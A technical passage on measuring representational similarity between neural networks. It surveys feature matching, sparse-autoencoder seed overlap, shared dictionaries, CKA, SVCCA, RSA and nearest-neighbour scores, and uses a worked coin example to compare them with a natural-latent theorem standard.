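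How well the map fits also matters, as do the inputs it is tested on. A linear map from a layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs can usually predict anything perfectly on those inputs, so the test has to use new inputs or far more inputs than neurons. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of four language models, using 1.7 million positions in text. On average, the maps explained 61% of the variance, which is a lot for models from four different developers but leaves enough unexplained that the maps could easily lose a particular direction.

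Model stitching avoids the need to decide how much explained variance is enough. Researchers run one network up to some layer, pass the activations through a learned linear map (plus a constant), and feed the result into the later layers of a second network. They call the two layers compatible if the combined network still performs well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise scenes, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. The test evaluates a whole layer on one task, so the map could lose a concept that the task doesn't need without affecting the result.

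### Matching features by when they fire

Correlation needs no map between spaces. Each neuron or dictionary feature produces one number for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit. If two models read the same tokens, one can correlate any feature of the first with any feature of the second. Writing aᵢ for the activations of feature i in model A and bⱼ for those of feature j in model B, the maximum pairwise correlation is

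$$\rho_i=\max_j \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i,b_j)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_j)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying a feature's activations by a positive number, or adding a constant, has no effect. Neither does the order in which the features happen to be listed. Mixing two features together does lower the score, which is why researchers prefer dictionary features to neurons.

For features that fire on few tokens, the correlation mostly measures how much those tokens overlap. If two features each fire with equal strength on 1,000 tokens out of a million and share 800 of those tokens, they correlate at 0.80. If instead one feature fires on 1,000 tokens about pines, and the other fires on those and 3,000 more about other trees, they correlate at 0.50, even though the second concept contains the first.

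Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this score in *Towards Universality* to compare two language models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, in which each position can draw directly on all earlier positions. Mamba-130M carries forward a running state that summarises the text so far. Both models have the same width, use the same tokens and were trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for every Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature most correlated with it.

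The average was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret alone, so Wang and colleagues computed the same average for three other comparisons. Neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity. Features in Pythia and in a second Pythia, trained from another random seed, averaged 0.76. When the researchers trained a second set of dictionaries on the same Pythia model, the two sets averaged 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did, and most of the gap from a perfect score was present even when both sets of dictionaries came from the same model. Matched features also tended to lie at corresponding depths, with features in Pythia's layer l usually matching features around Mamba's layer 2l.

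Wang and colleagues set no cut-off for calling two features the same. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner scoring above 0.95, but the pairs the researchers examined in this range were mostly simple features that fire on one token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features shared a theme but fired most strongly on different examples of it. The best matches are therefore the least interesting, since both models receive each token's identity as input, and a feature for the comma could match almost perfectly without either model having learned anything abstract.

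Taking a maximum has weaknesses too. Several Pythia features may share the same best match in Mamba, so a high average doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence. Two features that each fire only once will correlate perfectly if they happen to fire on the same token. Ognev and colleagues, who use the same kind of matching as a control, require both features to fire at least ten times.

### Changing only the random seed

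If a dictionary listed a network's own concepts, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should list them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. They trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, showing both the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. (Like many papers on sparse autoencoders, theirs calls the features "latents", which has nothing to do with the latents of the theorem standard.)

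Both dictionaries describe the same activation space, so their vectors can be compared by cosine similarity without first mapping one space to another. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds the activation. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one so that the average cosine was as high as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

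By this criterion, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more, and about 35% of a typical dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 features shared 30% of them.

The cut-off of 0.7 is not entirely arbitrary, because the cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour, instead of requiring one-to-one pairs, made almost no difference to the overlap. The training setup mattered more. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more features allowed to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features in common between seeds on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and an older training method that penalises total activation. Paulo and Belrose also got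 higher overlap with that method.

Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored this description 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted when the feature fired. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a network uses. Under the matching standard, a missing partner is therefore weak evidence of a missing concept, since another training run might have produced one.

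The 42% doesn't contradict the average of 0.81 reported by Wang and colleagues, who also compared dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. The 0.81 is an average correlation over tokens, with no limit on how many features may share a partner, while the 42% is the share of features that pass a strict one-to-one test on their weights. The dictionaries also came from different parts of the network and were trained with different methods. Someone who read only one of the two papers would misjudge how settled the question is.

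### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training a single dictionary for several models. In a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs into one list of feature strengths, and each decoder rebuilds its own model's activations from that list. For each batch of data, a universal sparse autoencoder encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model, and the decoders rebuild every model's activations from that encoding. In both cases, feature 17 is the same feature in every model because the design gives it the same number.

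Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that this can mean two things. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the activations of two models for the same input, Eᵢ and Eⱼ the encoders that turn them into lists of features, and Dⱼ the decoder for the second model. Then

$$\text{translation:}\quad D_j(E_i(x_i))\approx x_j \qquad\qquad \text{concept consistency:}\quad E_i(x_i)\approx E_j(x_j)$$

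Translation requires that one model's features be enough to rebuild the other model's activation, while concept consistency requires the two models' feature lists to match entry by entry. The two requirements are equivalent if each autoencoder rebuilds its own activations perfectly and no decoder turns two different lists into the same activation. Sparse dictionaries can in principle violate the second condition because they have many more features than the layer has dimensions. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for either property did not reliably produce the other.

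A crosscoder's combined list includes every model's contribution, so it contains what each decoder needs. But when the researchers used one encoder alone, it generally could not translate between models, and its list did not match the other encoders' lists.

Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their alignment score against human judgment. They showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one domain and asked which of two other sets belonged to the corresponding feature in another domain. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones. So the score tracks something people can see, but only roughly.

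SharedSAE, a method by Ognev and colleagues, covers Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four language models from different families with one to two billion parameters each. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first found about 4 million positions at which all four had just processed the same stretch of text. At each position, every model's encoder produces a list of 32,768 feature strengths. Half the time, the method rescales the four lists to the same overall magnitude, adds them, and keeps the 128 features with the largest totals. The other half of the time, it keeps the 128 strongest features from one randomly chosen model's list. In both cases, all four models use the same 128 features, but each model has its own strengths for them.

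The training objective for N models is, apart from a small term that revives unused features,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\mathrm{err}(x_m,\hat{x}_m)\;+\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}\mathrm{err}(x_{m'},\hat{x}_{m\to m'})$$

where err is the squared error relative to the squared length of the activation. The first sum penalises each model for rebuilding its own activations badly. The second penalises it when its features, suitably rescaled, rebuild another model's activations badly.

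Ognev and colleagues tested how well a feature's strengths agree across models by correlating them over 300,000 positions. The median correlation was 0.90 when the models selected features jointly, but this forces the features to be on or off together, which raises the correlation. When each model selected its features alone, the median was 0.785. For dictionaries trained separately and matched afterwards, it was 0.43, even though the researchers paired each feature with its best match. Two separately trained dictionaries for a single model, Qwen3, reached 0.77.

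The figure of 0.43 is far below the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba. This may be because Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training data, or because Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba for partners, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model. Even scores of the same kind can't be compared across studies without their baselines.

Some of the agreement between models comes from the training. In an earlier version of the setup, the median correlation was 0.87 with the cross-model penalty and 0.70 without it, with shared selection used in both cases. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three criteria for a shared feature: that the models select it for the same tokens and that they give it related strengths. The objective has no term for the third criterion, that the feature means the same thing in each model. A description that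 clearly fitted a feature in at least one model usually fitted it in the others too, but only about one feature in six had a description clear enough for this comparison. Measures of a feature's effect on a model's output agreed only moderately, with correlations around 0.5.

A shared dictionary is still evidence about the networks, since no training method could make unrelated activations predict one another on new text. The shared features explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and one model's features could explain about 75% of the variance in another's activations when the reconstruction was given the overall magnitude of the target activation. But the training objective supplies the correspondence between individual features, so the claim that feature 17 is the same in all four models is partly a discovery and partly a description of how the researchers built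 the dictionary.

### Scores for whole layers

A third group of scores compares all the activations in two layers without picking out any concept. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose. The idea is to leave the neurons aside and ask whether the two networks find the same pairs of inputs similar. With X and Y as before, XXᵀ is a table of inner products between every two inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives

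$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$$

Dividing by the size of each table puts the score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Rotating or reflecting a space leaves all inner products unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so none of these changes CKA. The map from (x, y) to (x + y, x − y) is a reflection combined with uniform scaling, so two layers related by it have a CKA of 1. Unequal stretching does change CKA. If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, tripling y alone lowers CKA to 0.78.

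Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that responds to such stretching. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starts turn out to have similar high-variance directions. Scale therefore carries information about what a network has learned. But low-variance directions hardly affect the resulting score, CKA. If two layers match perfectly on one direction with a variance of 100 and have nothing in common on ten others with a variance of 1 each, their CKA is 0.999.

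Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) makes the opposite choice. It first discards the directions with the least variance, often keeping enough to explain 99% of the total. It then finds one direction in each remaining space such that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the correlations are ρ₁ to ρₖ, the score is their average:

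$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

SVCCA weights every direction kept in the first step equally, so tripling y leaves the score at 1. More generally, an invertible linear transformation can change the score only if it changes which directions the first step keeps.

A similarity score that ignores all invertible linear transformations causes problems when data are scarce. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score cannot distinguish two layers if each layer's activations on the n inputs are linearly independent, because some linear map then takes one layer's activations exactly to the other's. Linear independence requires at least n neurons per layer, and image networks often have layers this wide.

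The same paper includes a practical test on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the researchers looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with the regression score R², and 9.9% and 15.1% with two versions of SVCCA. On transformers, all the scores did reasonably well, and CKA had no clear lead. The test also assumes that layers at the same position are the most alike, which is plausible for identical architectures but couldn't be assumed for a classifier and an image generator.

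Kornblith and colleagues interpret a CKA value by comparing it with others, such as those for untrained networks, and no particular value counts as a match. Classifiers trained on two different image collections had similar early layers but different later ones. The early layers were far more similar than those of a trained and an untrained network. The directions that two networks shared took up only a small part of the full space. In the last layer before the output, this shared part had about ten dimensions, as many as there were classes.

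Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity between people, between species, and with artificial networks. Like CKA, it starts from a table of comparisons between inputs, but usually uses distances:

$$D_{ij}(X)=\|x_i-x_j\|$$

The score is the correlation between the two spaces' distance tables. This is often a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, so rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a space doesn't change the score, and neither does any other distortion that preserves that order.

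### Pairing features, then comparing their geometry

Matching features in two dictionaries may point in unrelated directions, since each network has its own axes. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the features are still arranged similarly. For example, if the features for January and February lie close together in one model, do their counterparts lie close together in the other?

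Lan and colleagues first paired each feature in one dictionary with its most correlated feature in the other, using between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens for the main comparisons. They then threw out pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They put the decoder vectors for these pairs into two matrices and computed SVCCA and RSA, with each row representing a feature instead of an input, as in the usual versions of these scores. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random, and they called a result significant if fewer than 5% of shuffles scored at least as high.

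Nearly all pairs of layers passed, except those involving the first layer of a model. One of the best cases compared a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA was 0.70, against an average of 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. Some groups of related features also scored well on their own. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But 21 country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, against 0.17, and missed the cut-off.

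These results apply to the best-matched fifth of the features. Beating a random shuffle shows only that the pairing carries some information about the geometry, not that the geometries are alike. An RSA score of 0.195 is far above chance, but at that score distances between features in one model still predict distances in the other poorly. SVCCA can be high even then because it allows each space to be stretched to fit. Features can also match well individually without being arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 might have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

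### Nearest neighbours and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* rests mainly on a simpler score. For each input i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in the first network, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

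The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are closest to which in each space. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also introduced a hybrid with CKA, called CKNNA. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives its formula as that of CKA with the sums restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks.

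In their first experiment, reported in 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training goals and data. They ran all of them on the same photographs of places, then grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each solved. Models that solved more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. The weak models differed from one another as well as from the strong ones.

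They then compared vision models with language models. Because the two cannot take the same inputs, they gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether each picture had the same neighbours as its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from images paired with text, agreed even more closely with the language models, but this agreement fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that agreed more with a vision model called DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

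Huh and colleagues based their claim of a shared model of reality on these trends and a survey of earlier work. They explained the convergence partly by arguing that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. They also noted that convergence is limited because different senses pick up different things. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

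The measurements showed that agreement rose with competence. The claims that this rise has an endpoint and that the endpoint is a model of the world were conjectures. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. Even if the original interpretation is right, the score cannot identify which concepts two models share. A picture of a pine forest and its caption may have the same neighbours in both models because of the trees, the snow or the word "mountain".

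The table lists what each measure ignores, assuming that the researcher has centred the activations where the formula requires it.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | One concept or a whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within one space | Lengthening or shortening either direction; rotating both together | One concept |
| Cosine after a fitted linear map, for directions a network adds to its activations | Any invertible linear transformation of the space the direction comes from, if the fit has no penalty | One concept |
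| Regression R² | Any invertible linear transformation of the activations that do the predicting; rotation and uniform scaling of those predicted | Whole space |
| Maximum pairwise correlation | Positive scaling and shifting of each feature; reordering the features | One concept; its average describes a whole dictionary |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Whole space |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear transformation that keeps the same directions after the first step | Whole space, or a set of paired features |
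| RSA with distances and rank correlation | Rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling; any distortion that keeps the distances in order | Whole space, or a set of paired features |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that leaves each input with the same k neighbours | Whole space |

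## A worked example in which the two standards disagree

The invented example below has a world of four coins and networks of one or two neurons each, so a reader can check nearly every figure by hand. It can show that a result under one standard does not imply a result under the other, but not how often real networks behave this way.

### One world and four networks

Let S, C, D and T be independent fair coins, each recorded as +1 or −1. The observables are

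$$X_1=(S,\,C,\,D)\qquad X_2=(C,\,T)$$

Each observable determines C on its own, so C is a redund. Given C, only S and D remain unknown in X₁, and only T in X₂. These are independent, so C is also a mediator. C is therefore an exact natural latent, with an entropy of one bit.

Four networks receive X₁ as input and produce these activations:

$$P=(C)\qquad Q=(S,\;S\cdot C)\qquad R=(10S,\;C)\qquad V=(10S,\;D)$$

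P outputs only the natural latent, C. R also has a neuron for C, and another that records S on a scale ten times as large. Q has no neuron for C, but multiplying its two activations gives S·S·C, which equals C because S·S is always 1. V carries no information about C. So H(C|P), H(C|Q) and H(C|R) are all zero, while H(C|V) is one bit. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies the three zeros, since P, Q and R are all mediators and a mediator determines every redund. V is not a mediator, so the theorem does not apply to it.

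### The scores

When activations have a mean of zero, linear CKA depends only on covariances. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between the two networks' neurons. The denominator is the product of the Frobenius norms of the two networks' own covariance matrices.

For P and Q, the covariance of C with S is zero because the coins are independent. The covariance of C with S·C is the average of S·C·C, which equals the average of S, and that is also zero. The numerator is therefore 0, so the CKA is 0.

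The only non-zero covariance between P and R is 1, between their copies of C. R's neurons have variances of 100 and 1, so the norm of R's table is √10,001, and the CKA is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01. R and V share the neuron 10S, whose variance is 100, so their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

The table gives all six pairs, with the number of bits that each network leaves unknown about the other.

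| Pair | Linear CKA | Unknown about the second, given the first | Unknown about the first, given the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| P, R | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 |
| P, V | 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Q, R | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, V | 0.71 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| R, V | 0.9999 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Q and R are the only pair of whole layers that determine each other. But their CKA is lower than that of R and V, and no higher than that of Q and V, which share only S.

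P and Q hold different amounts of information, so the theorem standard counts C as the same in both but not the layers as a whole. A small change to the world gives a stricter case. Add D to X₂, which makes the pair (C, D) the natural latent, and take two networks with one neuron each, 2C + D and 2D − C. Each neuron takes a different value for each of the four combinations of C and D. Both networks therefore hold exactly the natural latent, and either neuron's value determines the other's. Their covariance is −2 + 2 = 0, so their CKA is also 0.

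In the other direction, R and V score very close to 1 although each lacks one of the other's two bits. With k in place of 10, their CKA is k⁴/(k⁴ + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. Only a score of exactly 1 guarantees that each layer determines the other on the inputs tested, because one is then a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on those inputs. So neither standard implies the other, at least for any cut-off an experimenter could use in practice.

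Running each of the eight possible inputs once gives these exact values. Experimenters usually have to estimate CKA from a sample, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator. With 100 randomly drawn inputs, the score for P and Q would average about 0.014, which is above the true value for P and R.

### Differences that a better score can remove

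Part of the disagreement comes from the transformations that each standard ignores. Conditional entropy ignores any one-to-one recoding. Linear CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, so it treats Q as different from the plain pair (S, C), although each is a one-to-one recoding of the other. If one plots Q's four possible activations as the corners of a square, C is +1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two. Neither neuron correlates with C, and neither does any weighted sum of them, because the covariance of C with aS + bS·C is a times the average of S·C plus b times the average of S, and both averages are zero. (Correlation is a slightly harsher test than accuracy here. A weighted sum with a cut-off can still classify three of the four corners correctly.)

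A more flexible version of CKA, which replaces the inner product of two activations with a Gaussian function of the distance between them, detects the connection. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they mainly used the linear one. But for P and Q, the linear version gives a score of 0, while the Gaussian version gives 0.54 with a width of 0.4 times the median distance, one of the settings they tried.

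Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this dependence explicit. They start from a definition close to the theorem standard, in which two representations are similar if neither adds information about the input once the other is given. They then restrict which maps a comparison may use and calculate the share of variance in each representation that the best permitted map from the other explains. The lower of the two shares is the pair's score. Allowing more maps can never lower this score. For Q and R it is 0.5 with linear maps and 1 with arbitrary ones. In tests on fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the version of the score that permits only rotation and uniform scaling.

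Flexible maps do nothing for R and V, however. Their score is 0.99 under linear maps and stays at 0.99 under arbitrary ones, because S accounts for 100/101 of the variance in each layer. The trouble there is weighting by variance, which Kornblith and colleagues show by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activations vary:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

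Here λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to the variances of the components in the two layers, and ⟨uᵢ,vⱼ⟩ is the correlation between component i of the first layer and component j of the second. In R and V, the match on S contributes 100 × 100 to the numerator, while a match between C and D would have contributed 1. SVCCA does even worse on R and V. If it keeps just enough components to explain 99% of the variance, it keeps S, discards C and D, and gives R and V a perfect score of 1. It gives P and R a score of 0.

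Rescaling every neuron to unit variance would help, lowering R with V to 0.5 and raising P with R to 0.71. But a feature can also dominate a layer by being duplicated. A hundred neurons that each output S contribute exactly as much to CKA as one neuron that outputs 10S, and rescaling would not remove the duplicates. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this kind of duplication to prove that RSA can stay well below 1 for two networks that compute the same function from the same distinct features. They propose counting each distinct feature once.

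They also give conditions under which matching scores do agree. Suppose linear maps relate two networks at two successive layers, and the task depends on the non-linear response of every neuron in the earlier layer. Then the individual neurons in that layer must also match, up to scaling. This makes the choice among matching scores less worrying for demanding tasks, but it would not help in comparing P with Q, because no linear map relates them.

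Trained networks show milder forms of the variance problem. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one linear and simple, the other highly non-linear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the non-linear one about 5%. Under RSA, it looked very similar to networks trained on the linear feature alone and very different from networks trained on the non-linear one alone. At a variance ratio of ten to one, R and V would still have a CKA of 0.99.

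Lampinen and colleagues point out that even flexible maps can fail. The relation between Q's neurons and C is an "exclusive or", and two networks can compute such a function through intermediate layers that discard different information. No map, linear or otherwise, can then fully convert one layer into the other. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes a similar point about determining whether a sum is odd, which networks can do using many different representations. Two layers that discard different information would fail the theorem standard as whole layers even if both networks gave the same answers.

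In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) searched directly for data that score highly without the relevant content. They started with random numbers and adjusted them to maximise a given score of their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. Even when CKA was close to 1, the artificial data showed which one the monkeys had to attend to less reliably than the recordings did. This resembles R and V, although Cloos and colleagues optimised their data for the score, and ordinary training does not.

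Much of this would matter less if researchers compared one concept at a time. P and R score 0.01 because CKA compares everything in both layers, and R mostly represents S. Researchers usually look for a single concept with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from activations. A linear probe predicts C from R perfectly, however large the neuron for S is. It fails on Q, but a probe that can multiply succeeds there. No probe does better than chance on V. Maximum pairwise correlation would also find the neuron for C in R. Almudévar and Ortega define a corresponding notion, functional similarity with respect to a task. If the task is to report C, then P, Q and R are all similar and V is not, which agrees with the theorem standard.

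However, a probe that can compute anything will find C in the raw input as easily as in a layer devoted to it, so success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe is more powerful. The researcher also has to know what C is before training the probe.

The two standards also use different units of error. Suppose a network outputs C but flips it in 5% of cases. Its correlation with C is 0.9, which most experimenters would call high, but H(C|output) is 0.29 bits, more than a quarter of the concept's entropy. There is no general way to convert correlation into conditional entropy, since Q's neurons each have zero correlation with C while Q as a whole leaves zero bits of uncertainty about it. One can estimate the conditional entropy directly for a handful of coins, but this is much harder for layers with thousands of neurons.

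Both standards miss some of the same differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and encouraged the neurons in some of them to specialise in particular digits. CKA between a specialised network and an ordinary one averaged 0.976, the same as between two ordinary ones. But the specialised networks classified only 28% of heavily blurred digits correctly, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones. CKA and conditional entropy both ignore rotations, so they can miss how a layer's work is divided among its neurons.

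### Differences that no score on activations can remove

The theorem covers every mediator, including those in networks that nobody has built. If we know that a fifth network's activations mediate between X₁ and X₂, we know without running it that they determine C. A CKA value describes one pair of networks on one set of inputs, and different inputs can reverse the result. If every test input had S = +1, Q would become (1, C) and R would become (10, C). P would then have a CKA of 1 with both, and the CKA of R and V would fall from 0.9999 to 0, though C would still be the natural latent. Better sampling protects against this problem, but measuring more pairs cannot prove a claim about all mediators.

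The most basic difference between the two standards is what defines the concept. C is the natural latent because of how X₁ relates to X₂, and none of the four networks receives X₂. If the second observable were (S, T) instead of (C, T), every activation and every score in the table would stay the same, but the natural latent would be S. R and V both determine S exactly, so these two networks, whose CKA is 0.9999, would no longer disagree about the natural latent. P encodes only C, so it would be the network that lacks the natural latent.

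Even when the world is fixed, the choice of observables can change which latents are natural. Suppose the second copy of C is moved from X₂ to X₁, leaving only T in X₂. The two observables then share no information, and only a constant is a natural latent. No probe or similarity score applied to P, Q, R and V can distinguish these cases, because the activations are identical in all of them. The researcher has to specify which parts of the world count as the observables and know how they vary together.

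## What an abstraction theorem predicts about activations

For a language model, the observables can be the context X₁, meaning all the text so far, and the next token X₂. The model turns a context x into a last-layer activation f(x), the *embedding*, and computes its next-token probabilities from the embedding alone. Under the model's own distribution, the context therefore gives no further information about the next token once the embedding is known, so the embedding is an exact mediator. This satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition, which applies to each agent's own model rather than to the actual distribution of text.

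### What the embedding must contain

The embedding is not a redund, because the next token does not determine it. Many contexts can precede the word "the", and most of them have different embeddings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one token carries at most 15.6 bits of information. The embedding is therefore not a natural latent, so the isomorphism result does not apply to the embeddings of two models.

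The inequality between mediators and redunds does apply, so anything that can be computed from the context alone and also from the next token alone must be recoverable from each model's embedding. In its exact form, this guarantee is trivial. These models produce probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token has nonzero probability after every context. The table of contexts against tokens therefore has no empty cells and forms a single block, so the only exact redunds are constants.

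The approximate guarantee has some implications for activations. Suppose half of a corpus is in English and half in Russian, and two models each assign a probability of 0.001 to a switch of alphabet after any context. The next token determines its own alphabet, and the context leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about that alphabet. Each model's embedding can then leave at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it. A study should be able to decode the alphabet from both models' last layers, though perhaps not from a single direction or dictionary feature. The theorem has no implications for most of what else the layers contain.

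If X₂ were the next thousand tokens, more information would be redundant, such as the topic or the characters' names. But later positions in a transformer directly use the activations at all earlier positions, so the embedding at one position would no longer mediate between past and future text. Only the activations at all positions so far, taken together, are guaranteed to mediate, and they are much larger than the text itself. A model such as Mamba would suit the theorem better because it carries forward only its running state.

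### Linear identifiability

A different theorem has much stronger implications for last layers. It goes back to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate it with a short proof. It covers models that give each token y a vector g(y), the *unembedding*, and score the token by its inner product with the embedding:

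$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

GPT-2 and many image classifiers have this form. Fix a reference token y₀ and take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀. The denominator cancels, leaving f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′, always gives the same probabilities, it gives the same log-ratios:

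$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

Suppose both embeddings have M dimensions. Choose M tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ hold the second model's differences for the same tokens. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and since L has an inverse,

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$$

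The *diversity condition* requires that such tokens exist and that the embeddings also span the whole space, which makes A invertible. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so there are plenty to choose from. The two models can differ in architecture and depth, as long as they share the labels and the number of dimensions in the last layer.

Only half of this conclusion follows from mediation, namely that any activation through which a model makes its predictions must determine those predictions. The converse, that the predictions determine the activation, follows from the inner product, because the log-ratios give M linear equations that can be solved for f(x). Two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must therefore have the same embedding, however different their meanings. Wentworth and Lorell informally expected something like this of any system that predicts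 through a narrow channel. Here it can be proved, but the proof doesn't use redundancy.

Whether a linear map relates the models' representations depends on the form of the models. A third model could scramble its embedding one-to-one, then undo the scrambling in an extra layer before the inner product. It would make the same predictions. Its scrambled layer would still be a mediator, and that layer and the other models' embeddings would determine each other. But they might not be related by a linear map, because the scrambled layer does not enter the inner product directly.

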